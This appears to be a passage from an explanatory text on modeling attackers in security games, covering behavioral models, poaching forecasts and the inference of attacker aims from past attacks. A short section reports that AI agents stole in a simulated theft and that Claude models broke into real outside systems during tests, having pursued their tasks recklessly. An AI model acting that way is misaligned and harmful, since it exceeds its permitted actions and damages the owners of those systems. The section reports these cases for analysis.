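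Every gate is worth about 1.65 points to the player. The plan assumes that he breaks the tie in the defender's favor by choosing gate 6. The defender could give a perfect maximizer a reason to choose gate 6 by guarding it very slightly less, but most people would not notice such a small advantage. Players most often chose gate 8, which had the fewest guards, and the defender averaged −1.59 instead of 2.67. If the players had chosen at random, she would have averaged −0.84, so most of the shortfall comes from the near-tie and the rest from the players' preference for gate 8.

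| Plan | Score against a perfect maximizer | Score against the players |
|---|---|---|
| Best against a perfect maximizer | 2.67 | −1.59 |
| Best against quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Worst case | −0.52 | −0.55 |

Under the worst-case plan, the defender scores about the same whichever gate the player chooses. The quantal-response plan did better than the worst-case plan on all seven sets of payoffs and better than the plan for a perfect maximizer on six, all by statistically significant margins.

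The players' departures were partly systematic. With the worst-case plan in place, gate 4 was the best choice, worth 6.1 points to the player, followed by gate 7 at 4.9 and gate 6 at 3.9. Half the players chose gate 4, but 28% chose gate 6 and only 10% chose gate 7. Quantal response predicts the opposite order for gates 6 and 7, because it always makes the more valuable gate more popular. A player caught at gate 6 loses 2 points, compared with 9 at gate 7 and 8 at gate 4, so many players were probably trying to avoid a large loss.

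A cautious player can still maximize expected utility, as the cautious thief did. But each point was worth only one cent. With the thief's type of utility function, a player who prefers gate 6 to gate 4 would have to be so cautious that he would refuse a 50-50 bet between losing three cents and winning any amount, however large. These players more plausibly used a rule of thumb, such as avoiding gates with large penalties.

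Yang and colleagues also tried a version of quantal response that gives extra weight to the gate with the fewest guards. It helped when the ordinary version had left almost no guards at a gate where a successful attack would do serious damage. More than 10% of players chose such a gate under the ordinary plans, but none did under the new plan, which put more guards there.

### What players believe about the guards

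A player's choice also depends on how he interprets what he sees. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) ran a similar game in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, with 218 people and 2,960 rounds, this time with pirates guarding eight doors. Some players saw no earlier rounds, some saw where the pirates had stood in 5 or 20 rounds, and some were told the exact probabilities. The players were engineering students, who started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point.

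Pita and colleagues' method, COBRA, assumes that the player may choose any door worth within 2.5 points of the best, and prepares for whichever of these would be worst for the pirates. It also assumes that the player's estimate of how often each door is guarded lies between the pirates' real strategy and an even spread of guards. With three guards and eight doors, an even spread would give each door a guard 37.5% of the time. If the player gives the even spread a weight of 0.37, he will treat a door that has a guard 7% of the time as if it had one about 18% of the time.

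When players knew the exact probabilities, COBRA with this weight averaged −0.33 on one set of payoffs, while the plan for a perfect maximizer averaged −2.19. The weighted version also beat a version of COBRA that assumed players would believe the probabilities they were given. This suggests that people may keep expecting equal probabilities even after learning the real ones. So an attacker in a gray-box model may not use a fact correctly even if he has access to it.

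The gap was so large partly because Pita and colleagues chose payoffs that made small departures by the attacker hurt the defender badly. They also included a zero-sum game, in which a defender who plans for a perfect maximizer can only benefit if the attacker departs from his best choice. His mistakes can hurt her only when he wants something other than her loss, but those are also the cases where she can gain the most from modeling his incentives.

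### A fitted model against a robust method

A defender who doubts that attackers maximize expected utility can either model their behavior or limit the damage from departures without predicting them. Pita, John and colleagues took the second approach in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, with a method called MATCH. It finds the defender's best plan against a perfect maximizer, on the condition that if the attacker picks a gate other than his best one, she loses at most β times as much as he does.

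With β at 1, MATCH would rule out the first plan in the eight-gate example, because a player who picks gate 8 instead of gate 6 gives up almost nothing while the defender loses 6.69 points. A very large β removes the condition, which leaves the plan for a perfect maximizer. Setting β to 0 gives the same guarantee as the worst-case plan.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal-response plan in an experiment with 363 players and 8,823 games. On 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better on 42 and significantly worse on 6. The quantal-response model failed a statistical test of fit on 83 of the 100. Pita and colleagues then estimated a new λ for each of 15 sets on which MATCH had won. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value fitted to one set of payoffs may be useless for another. MATCH still won on 8 of the 15 against the refitted plans, with no significant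 difference on the other 7.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replied with a better model. *Subjective-utility quantal response* (SUQR) keeps the quantal-response formula but replaces expected utility with a weighted sum:

Û = w₁x + w₂R + w₃P,

where x is the probability of a guard, R is the player's reward, and P is his penalty, written as a negative number. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people's choices in 10 games and got −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15, with λ fixed at 1. Ten percentage points more chance of a guard therefore deter a player as much as a reward 2.7 points smaller. In expected utility, extra guards matter more when more is at stake, but in SUQR they matter equally at every gate.

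SUQR predicts that 46% of players would choose gate 8 in the earlier table, and 36% did. Ordinary quantal response predicts about 12%, because all the gates are nearly tied. But SUQR predicts only 2% for gate 6, which 23% chose. A defender using SUQR would have expected a score of −2.23, and one using quantal response would have expected −0.83. The actual score was −1.59. SUQR did better overall, fitting the players' choices on 51% of the test sets of payoffs, compared with 8% for quantal response.

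In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games in total. The next table shows, for each model, the number of payoff sets on which a plan built on that model did significantly better or worse than MATCH.

| Model | Players | Model better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | Online workers, 8 gates | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| SUQR | Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
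| SUQR, against an improved MATCH | Online workers, 8 gates | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| SUQR | Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR | Online workers, 24 gates | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SUQR with new weights | Online workers, 24 gates | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that modeling attackers is worthwhile. Their results support this most clearly when the defender has data on the same kind of attacker in the same kind of game. The model's lead over MATCH shrank when they changed the players or the number of gates without refitting the weights, and grew again after they fitted new weights for the larger game. The improved MATCH also used SUQR's weighted sum and relied on SUQR to choose β, so the small gap in that row is between two ways of using the same behavioral model.

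The experts were 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Their estimated λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, and they earned more in 34 of 44 games. They were still far from perfect maximizers. The SUQR plan beat the plan for a perfect maximizer on all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was significant on 19.

### Poachers

Real attackers have more at stake than a few cents, and defenders know much less about their choices. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Kar, Ford and colleagues used 13 years of ranger records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda to compare two ways of forecasting where poachers would strike. They divided the park into 2,522 squares of one square kilometer. CAPTURE, a descendant of SUQR, scores each square by a weighted sum of features such as animal density, distance to water and ranger patrols, and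 turns the score into a probability. INTERCEPT makes no assumption about how poachers choose. It takes a majority vote of five decision trees, each of which classifies a square through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged squares where rangers found poaching, and recall is the share of squares with poaching that the model flagged. The F1 score combines the two.

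| Test year | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | CAPTURE | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 2014 | INTERCEPT | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 2015 | CAPTURE | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 2015 | INTERCEPT | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

CAPTURE also used patrol data from the period it was predicting, which a real forecaster would not have. When Kar and colleagues gave the model only the previous period's patrols, which poachers are also more likely to know about, its F1 score fell to 0.13 in 2014 and 0.19 in 2015.

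These results count against CAPTURE more than against the idea that poachers weigh gains and risks. Kar and colleagues point out that rangers find few signs of poaching and miss many others, which leaves too little reliable data for a complex model. CAPTURE was also trained mainly to predict what rangers would find instead of where poachers would go, and it sometimes predicted near-certain attacks on 80% of the squares. Several standard methods that assume nothing about poachers' choices also did badly, including logistic regression, which predicted no attacks anywhere.

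Kar and colleagues then sent rangers for a month to two seldom-patrolled areas that INTERCEPT had flagged. The rangers recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, compared with a monthly average of 2.28 in and around those areas. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares, but 19 of the 25 findings were signs of trespassing. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) calls this trial inconclusive because it had no control group. Rangers might have found more signs in any area they searched harder.

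Later tests included areas with low forecasts for comparison. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes an eight-month trial in which rangers went to 27 areas with either a high or a low predicted threat. Xu and colleagues find this more convincing, but note that only 9% of the areas were in the high-risk group. In their own tests, they used three levels of risk and added a park in Cambodia and another in Uganda. They report that the forecasts also had predictive power in the new parks. Rangers in the Cambodian park removed more than 1,000 snares in one month.

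A good forecast of where poachers go under current patrols may still fail after the patrols change, just as the bank misjudged the strict rule by relying on its records of large frauds. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) mentions a 2021 study which found that when rangers patrol an area more, poaching there falls in the next period, but poachers move to neighboring areas. This fits an incentive-based model, though it doesn't show that poachers choose the best alternative. A planner who is changing the patrols therefore needs some account of how poachers will respond, even if decision trees make better forecasts while the patrols stay the same.

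### Biases that a defender could exploit

If hackers share common human biases, a defender may be able to exploit those biases. ReSCIND, a research program run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, is looking for ways to do this. One candidate bias is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. It is part of *prospect theory*, a model of choice under risk in which people also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

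In the fraud example, a small purchase wins the thief $200 or loses him $300, so the bank has to block 40% of small purchases to deter a thief who cares only about his average profit. Yang and colleagues give typical values for prospect theory, in which losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. A thief whose biases fit those values would give up once the bank blocked about 14%, so the bank would annoy far fewer honest customers.

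However, the evidence for prospect theory in security games is mixed. Fewer than 30% of Yang and colleagues' players chose the gate prospect theory predicted, and plans based on it did worse overall than plans based on quantal response. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* found that people distort probabilities, but not in the way prospect theory describes. Combining prospect theory with SUQR still improved the predictions. A bank that set its rule at 14% without testing real thieves would be betting that they have the bias prospect theory describes. If they don't, a small purchase at that rate is worth $130 to them.

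### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent can calculate expected values quickly, but it doesn't always find the most profitable attack. In the simulated theft described earlier, GPT-5 stole less than a third as much as Claude Opus 4.5 did using the same flaw. An attacker who lets a program search for the most profitable instructions, as in Wang and colleagues' negotiation games, may come closer to maximizing expected utility than the agent would by itself.

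An agent may also attack a system even when nobody wants anything from its owner. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

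These cases fit the model of a deliberate attacker poorly. One could describe such an agent as maximizing success on its task while wrongly believing that its target is simulated. But the victim could hardly have predicted the attack by asking who would profit from it, and the threat of punishment would not deter an agent that thinks the target is simulated. Owners of outside systems may need to plan for this kind of intrusion as they would for an accident, by estimating how often it happens and how much damage it does.

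### Expected utility as a planning benchmark

A defender might accept this evidence and still plan for a perfect maximizer, because she is most worried about capable attackers. The experts were closer to perfect maximizers than the online workers, and a professional criminal has more time and practice than either group had, and more money at stake. A plan that relies on attackers' mistakes may also fail once they learn.

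The eight-gate example supports this argument only in part. Compared with the plan for a perfect maximizer, the quantal-response plan loses about 2 points against a perfect maximizer and gains 1.8 against people like the players. If the defender thinks she must face one of these two types of attacker, she should use the plan for a perfect maximizer when she is more than about 47% sure that she faces one.

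But this calculation also assumes that she knows the attacker's payoffs exactly. If the reward at gate 8 were worth 2.2 points to him instead of 2, a perfect maximizer would choose that gate, and her expected score would fall from 2.67 to −4.02. Planning for a more capable attacker does not remove this danger, because the plan relies on gates that are nearly tied in utility for him, and a small error in her estimates can change which one he chooses.

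Adversarial risk analysis offers some protection against such errors, because the simulated maximizers differ in their utilities, which spreads the defender's forecast over all the nearly tied attacks. If her errors about the value of each attack are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the forecast has exactly the quantal-response formula. She therefore can't tell from a single choice by each attacker whether attackers make mistakes or have tastes she doesn't know. The difference may not matter for planning against one attack, but it matters more over time, because an attacker who makes mistakes may learn to avoid them, while one with unusual tastes has no reason to change.

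The defender can also start from a forecast and limit her losses if it is wrong, as in MATCH. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) applies a related idea to poaching. Its method learns a model of poachers' behavior from data and chooses patrols for the worst behavior within a set distance of that model. The defender still has to choose the distance. If it is too small, her plan relies on a model that may be wrong, and if it is too large, she is back to worst-case planning.

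## Learning incentives from past attacks

A defender can improve her model of the attacker as attacks arrive. In the earlier simulation, the bank drew thieves with different beliefs and losses, and 38% of them tried a large purchase. If a real large purchase arrives, the bank can keep the simulated thieves who would have made it and drop the rest. It had thought losses of $300, $1,000 and $3,000 equally likely. Of the thieves it keeps, 64% lose $300, 36% lose $1,000 and none lose $3,000. On average, they assign the strict rule a probability of 0.31, down from 0.5. So the thief probably has less to lose than the bank assumed, or is less worried about a strict rule, or both. The bank can't tell which from one purchase, because either would make a large purchase more attractive.

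To forecast an attack, the bank works out the attacker's best choice from his aims, knowledge and limits. It is now solving the *inverse problem* of finding the aims, knowledge and limits that would have made his past attacks his best choice.

### Several explanations for the same purchases

Suppose a thief attempts two large purchases in a row at a bank with the strict rule, and the bank blocks both. The table shows three thieves who would make both attempts. Each entry gives a large purchase's value to the thief, then a small one's, considering one purchase at a time. The first two thieves revise their beliefs about the rule after each block.

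| Thief | At the start | After one block | After two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the two rules equally likely, loses $300 per block | $448, $163 | $190, $157 | $5, $154 |
| Is 75% sure the rule is strict, loses $50 per block | $334, $178 | $191, $177 | $115, $176 |
| Knows the rule is strict, loses $300 per block, likes to gamble | $590, $167 | $590, $167 | $590, $167 |

The first thief is badly informed, the second has little to lose, and the third enjoys the risk. A third purchase would identify the gambler, who would try another large one, but it would not distinguish the other two, who would both switch to small ones.

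If the bank announced that it would block 41% of small purchases, the first thief would expect to lose $5 on each and would give up, while the second would expect to make $97.50 and would carry on. The thief's response would therefore show the bank which of the two it faced. In general, a defender learns more from attacks on several different defences than from many attacks on one. *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (2019) cites a result that attackers' responses to three defences are enough to learn a model like SUQR, the weighted-sum model fitted to players in the guard games.

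The two purchases rule out some explanations. A thief who knew the rule was strict and cared only about his average profit would never have tried a large purchase. Even if a block cost him nothing, he would make an average of $100 from the large purchase and $180 from the small one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) recommends estimating a set of utility functions instead of a single one, because any function that ranks the options in the same order explains the choices equally well. This seriously limits a defender, because attackers with the same ranking can choose differently under uncertainty. The bank should keep every utility function that fits the thief's past choices, give each a probability, and check whether its next decision depends on which one is real.

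### Reconstructing an attacker from his attacks

Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, tested how much a defender can infer about an attacker who alters the inputs to a simple model. Their attacker has an estimate of the model, limits on how he can change an input, and preferences among changes in the output. For a linear model, he picks the change a that maximizes

‖M′a‖_W, subject to ‖a‖_C ≤ c.

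Here M′ is the attacker's estimate of the model, W weights the outputs by how much he cares about them, and C and c determine how far he can change each feature. The defender knows the form of his problem but not the values in it. SHERLOC searches for values that make his best attacks as close as possible to the attacks she observed.

Choi and colleagues prove that a close match doesn't identify the attacker. If the model is linear, any choice of two of the three parts can explain an observed attack, as long as the third is chosen to fit. Suppose costs grow with the square of the change, and an attacker raises one feature by 2 and another by 1. He may believe that the first counts twice as much in the score, or he may believe that they count equally but find the first half as costly to change. Seeing more attacks doesn't help, because his best change to a linear model is the same for every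 input. With a polynomial model, which also uses squares and products of the features, his best change depends on the input, so each attack adds some evidence.

The next table shows how well SHERLOC recovered each part from simulated attacks on artificial data. A score of 1 is as good as knowing the truth, and 0 is no better than the defender's starting guess.

| Part of the attacker | Linear, 2 features | Linear, 16 features | Polynomial, 16 features |
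|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Aims | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Knowledge | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.64 to 0.72 |

In all of these tests, the inferred attacker reproduced the attacks almost perfectly. The recovery scores somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Choi and colleagues report the best version of the method for each setting. For the limits in the linear tests, they also told the defender how much the attacker's abilities varied, though not in which directions. Knowledge was the hardest part to recover from attacks on polynomial models. In a test with 12 features, increasing the number of attacks from 100 to 5,000 raised the knowledge score only from about 0.47 to about 0.50.

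SHERLOC did less well on real data. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, it matched the attacks on a linear model perfectly, but its estimate of the attacker's limits scored −11.7, far worse than the starting guess.

Choi and colleagues then trained models to resist the inferred attacker and compared them with models trained against the starting guess and the true attacker. The table's last column gives the share of the possible improvement that came from training against the inferred attacker.

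| Part inferred | Model and data | Improvement from knowing the true attacker | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Linear, energy | 0.14 in R² | 99% to 100% |
| Knowledge | Linear, handwritten digits | 0.065 | 95% to 97% |
| Knowledge | Linear, breast cancer | 0.04 | 89% to 99% |
| Knowledge | Polynomial, handwritten digits | 0.03 | 100% |
| Aims | Polynomial, handwritten digits | 0.02 to 0.03 | 72% to 105% |

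R² is the share of variation that a regression explains, and the other improvements are in the probability the model gives to the correct label. Choi and colleagues summarize the results as roughly 90% to 100% of the gain available to a defender who knows the true attacker. Most of this came from observing the attacks. With the same background information but no attacks to observe, a defender inferring the attacker's aims achieved only 15% to 20% of that gain.

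The percentages are high, but most are shares of a small improvement. For the attacker's limits, the possible improvement was so small that Choi and colleagues could not measure a share of it. The defender also had the original version of every altered input, whereas a bank doesn't know what a disguised payment would otherwise have looked like.

A defence can work even when the estimate behind it is wrong. On the linear digits model, the estimate of the attacker's knowledge was hardly better than the starting guess, but the defence achieved at least 95% of the possible gain. This happened because the estimated attacker and the real one make the same attacks, so a defence against one also stops the other. This holds only while their attacks stay the same. For example, the badly informed thief and the thief with little to lose were indistinguishable until the bank changed its rule.

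Ehrenberg and colleagues ran a simpler test of the same idea on photographs with ten possible labels. They generated attackers who wanted one, two or three particular wrong labels for each kind of image, and tried to recover these targets with two methods. The first assumes that the attacker wanted the label the network gave. The second simulates an attack toward every possible label and picks the label whose attack looks most similar to the actual alteration.

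Both methods recovered every target when the attacks were on an ordinary network. The second method also recovered every target on an adversarially trained network. There, when attackers had one target per label, the first method identified the target of only 54% of attacks, but it recovered 90% of the attackers' targets by taking the most common labels for each kind of image. When attackers had three targets per label, the same approach recovered 77%.

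The first method does worse on a robust network because many attacks fail, and the resulting label is often not the one the attacker wanted. When attackers have several targets per label, they mostly succeed on the easy ones, so the hard ones rarely appear in the data. A good defence can therefore hide some of the attacker's aims from a defender who records only outcomes. She should also keep the altered inputs, and the originals if she can get them.

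### Attackers who mislead the defender

So far the attackers have acted on their real aims. An attacker who knows that the defender is learning from him may do better by pretending to have other aims. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two targets. Each cell shows the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

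| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard at B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The defender values both targets equally, but the attacker values A three times as much as B. If she knows this, she guards A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. His expected utility is then 0.75 whichever target he attacks. By the usual convention, he breaks the tie in her favor and attacks A, so her expected utility is −0.25.

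Now suppose the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs and learns them from his attacks. He behaves as if A were worth only 1 to him, the same as B, so she guards each target half the time. He then attacks A. Because A is really worth 3 to him, he gets 1.5, twice as much as before, and she gets −0.5. As long as he keeps this up, she can't distinguish him from an attacker who values both targets equally, since such an attacker would be indifferent between them and could also choose A.

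He made the game look zero-sum by pretending to have these aims. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in this kind of security game an attacker can always do best with a lie that leads the defender to her worst-case plan. She could have computed that plan without observing any attacks, so learning from them leaves her no better or worse off than planning for the worst case from the start.

That floor holds only while the attacker keeps acting as if his false aims were real. Suppose he pretends that B is worth 3 and A is worth 1. The defender will then guard B three-quarters of the time. If he then attacks A, he expects 2.25 and she expects −0.75, which is worse than her worst-case plan guarantees. Gan, Guo and colleagues leave such switches out of their model because they would alert the defender, but an attacker who needs only one success may not mind alerting her.

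In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show that in any game where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, the second player can efficiently compute false payoffs that are optimal, or very nearly so, for deceiving the first. His responses must fit payoffs that some real player could have, because arbitrary responses may give him away. For example, suppose a guard divides his time between A and B. An attacker who chooses A when the guard is there 30% or 50% of the time, but B when the guard is at A 40% of the time, can't have fixed payoffs.

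### Countermeasures

The defender can make a lie less rewarding by changing how she uses what she learns. In the example, whenever she concludes that she should guard each target half the time, she could guard B only 49% of the time. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would then attack B. A deceiver has to attack B too, or he would reveal his lie, and this gives him a payoff of 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest. If the attacker really does value the targets equally, this precaution lowers the defender's payoff by just 0.01.

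Gan, Guo and colleagues extend this into a policy that specifies in advance how the defender will respond to each type of attacker she might infer. They give an efficient way to compute the best policy for a finite list of types. For other cases, they propose a policy that uses the quantal-response formula to randomize over the ties a deceiver exploits. In randomly generated games, ignoring manipulation usually reduced the defender's payoff very little. The loss was much larger when the list included an attacker whose gains exactly matched her losses, because the other attackers all wanted to imitate that type. The best policy then recovered much of the loss, and sometimes nearly all of it. A defender who can confidently rule out some aims therefore leaves an attacker fewer types to imitate.

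Ignoring deception can hurt the defender more in other games. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) construct a game in which a defender who allows for deception does better, by an arbitrarily large factor, than one who ignores it. They also prove that even approximating the best policy is computationally intractable in general. Deception can occasionally help both sides, as in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where a false show of goodwill persuades the first player to cooperate.

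Another countermeasure is to learn slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study attackers who value future gains less than present ones. If the defender waits D rounds before acting on what she sees, such an attacker will sacrifice at most

γ^D / (1 − γ)

in any round to mislead her, where payoffs run from 0 to 1 and γ is the value he puts on a gain one round later. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, this is about 0.05, so his attacks will be close to honest. With γ = 0.99, she would have to wait about 760 rounds for the same protection. Delay should therefore work better against a thief who expects to lose his account within weeks than against a patient state agency, and it also leaves her slower to respond to real changes.

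Researchers disagree about how much a defender can learn from an opponent who plans as far ahead as she does. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) shows that in some games, a player facing a fully informed opponent can never do as well as if she had known the game from the start. Either she doesn't learn enough, or using what she learned would have given her opponent a reason to behave differently earlier. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a more optimistic result for randomly generated games, where the probability that learning helps approaches one as the number of possible opponent types grows.

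The two results use different standards. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether learning can always close the whole gap, so a single game where it can't is enough for a negative answer. Albert and colleagues ask whether learning beats not learning, and they let the learner commit to her policy in advance. A defender can reasonably expect to gain from learning, but less than if the attacker didn't know she was watching.

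Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how the damage grows with the amount of manipulation. In their game, a leader sets incentives for a follower whose type she has to learn, and a budget limits how far his actions can depart in total from his honest responses. When the budget is zero, her cumulative loss can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Once the budget exceeds that logarithm, her loss grows in proportion to the budget, up to the number of rounds. A simple learning rule achieves this rate, and no rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. A little manipulation can help her if her learning rule is biased and he happens to push her estimate back toward the truth. The game has a special mathematical form and is not about security, but it suggests that a defender should ask how much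 pretending an attacker can do, since a thief, for example, may lose a card each time he fakes an attack.

### Signs that a fitted model is failing

Attacks that the model rated improbable are the most obvious sign that it is wrong. One such attack is weak evidence, but several together are informative. For example, the bank's model might forecast that 10% of fraud attempts will be large, and then 6 of the next 20 are. If the forecast were right, 6 or more large attempts out of 20 would occur only about 1% of the time. A bank that runs this check every week should still expect a false alarm roughly every two years.

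A shift in attacks after a change of defence is harder to interpret, because a good model predicts some shifts. Thieves should move from large purchases to small ones when they learn that a bank has become strict. The defender should write down her forecast before each change so that she can recognize unexpected shifts. She should also watch her estimates of things that her defence can't affect. The price of a stolen card doesn't depend on the bank's rule, so if the estimated loss per block jumps whenever the rule changes, the estimate probably includes effects of the thief's beliefs or his way of choosing. An abrupt change in his attacks soon after she adopts a defence based on earlier ones may also mean that he used those earlier attacks to mislead her.

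Sometimes no fixed aims can explain what an attacker does. Suppose he spends $100 a month on stolen cards and fake accounts. In the first month cards cost $10 and accounts $20, and he buys two cards and four accounts. In the second month the prices are reversed, and he buys four cards and two accounts. In either month, the other month's selection would have cost only $80. His first choice implies that he prefers the first selection, and his second choice implies the opposite. Krishnamurthy describes a general version of this test, based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which checks whether a series of choices fits any utility function that always values more of each good. If an attacker's choices fail the test, he may have changed his aims or made mistakes, or two people may have made the choices.

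Passing the test is weaker evidence, especially with few observations. An attacker can also obscure the evidence on purpose. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) describes a radar that chooses slightly worse responses so that an enemy can't recover its utility function. According to Krishnamurthy, small sacrifices in performance are enough to hide a good deal about that function.

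Missing data can make a wrong model of attackers seem to fit. Suppose a strict bank blocks 95% of thieves' large purchases and 10% of their small ones, and finds out only about the ones it blocks. If thieves attempt 100 of each, the bank will record 95 large purchases and 10 small ones, and may conclude that most thieves seek risk or don't know its rule. Dividing each count by the probability of a block would recover the true numbers, but the bank has to find some of the fraud it missed to know those probabilities. It can use cardholders' complaints or investigate a random sample of approved payments. Rangers' records of poaching also omit the poaching they don't detect.

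Thieves who stay away leave no record. In the simulation at the start of this section, three-quarters of the thieves who would lose $3,000 never attacked. A bank that estimates thieves' losses only from those who attack will conclude that few thieves have much to lose, and it won't expect those who stayed away to attack if it relaxes its rule.
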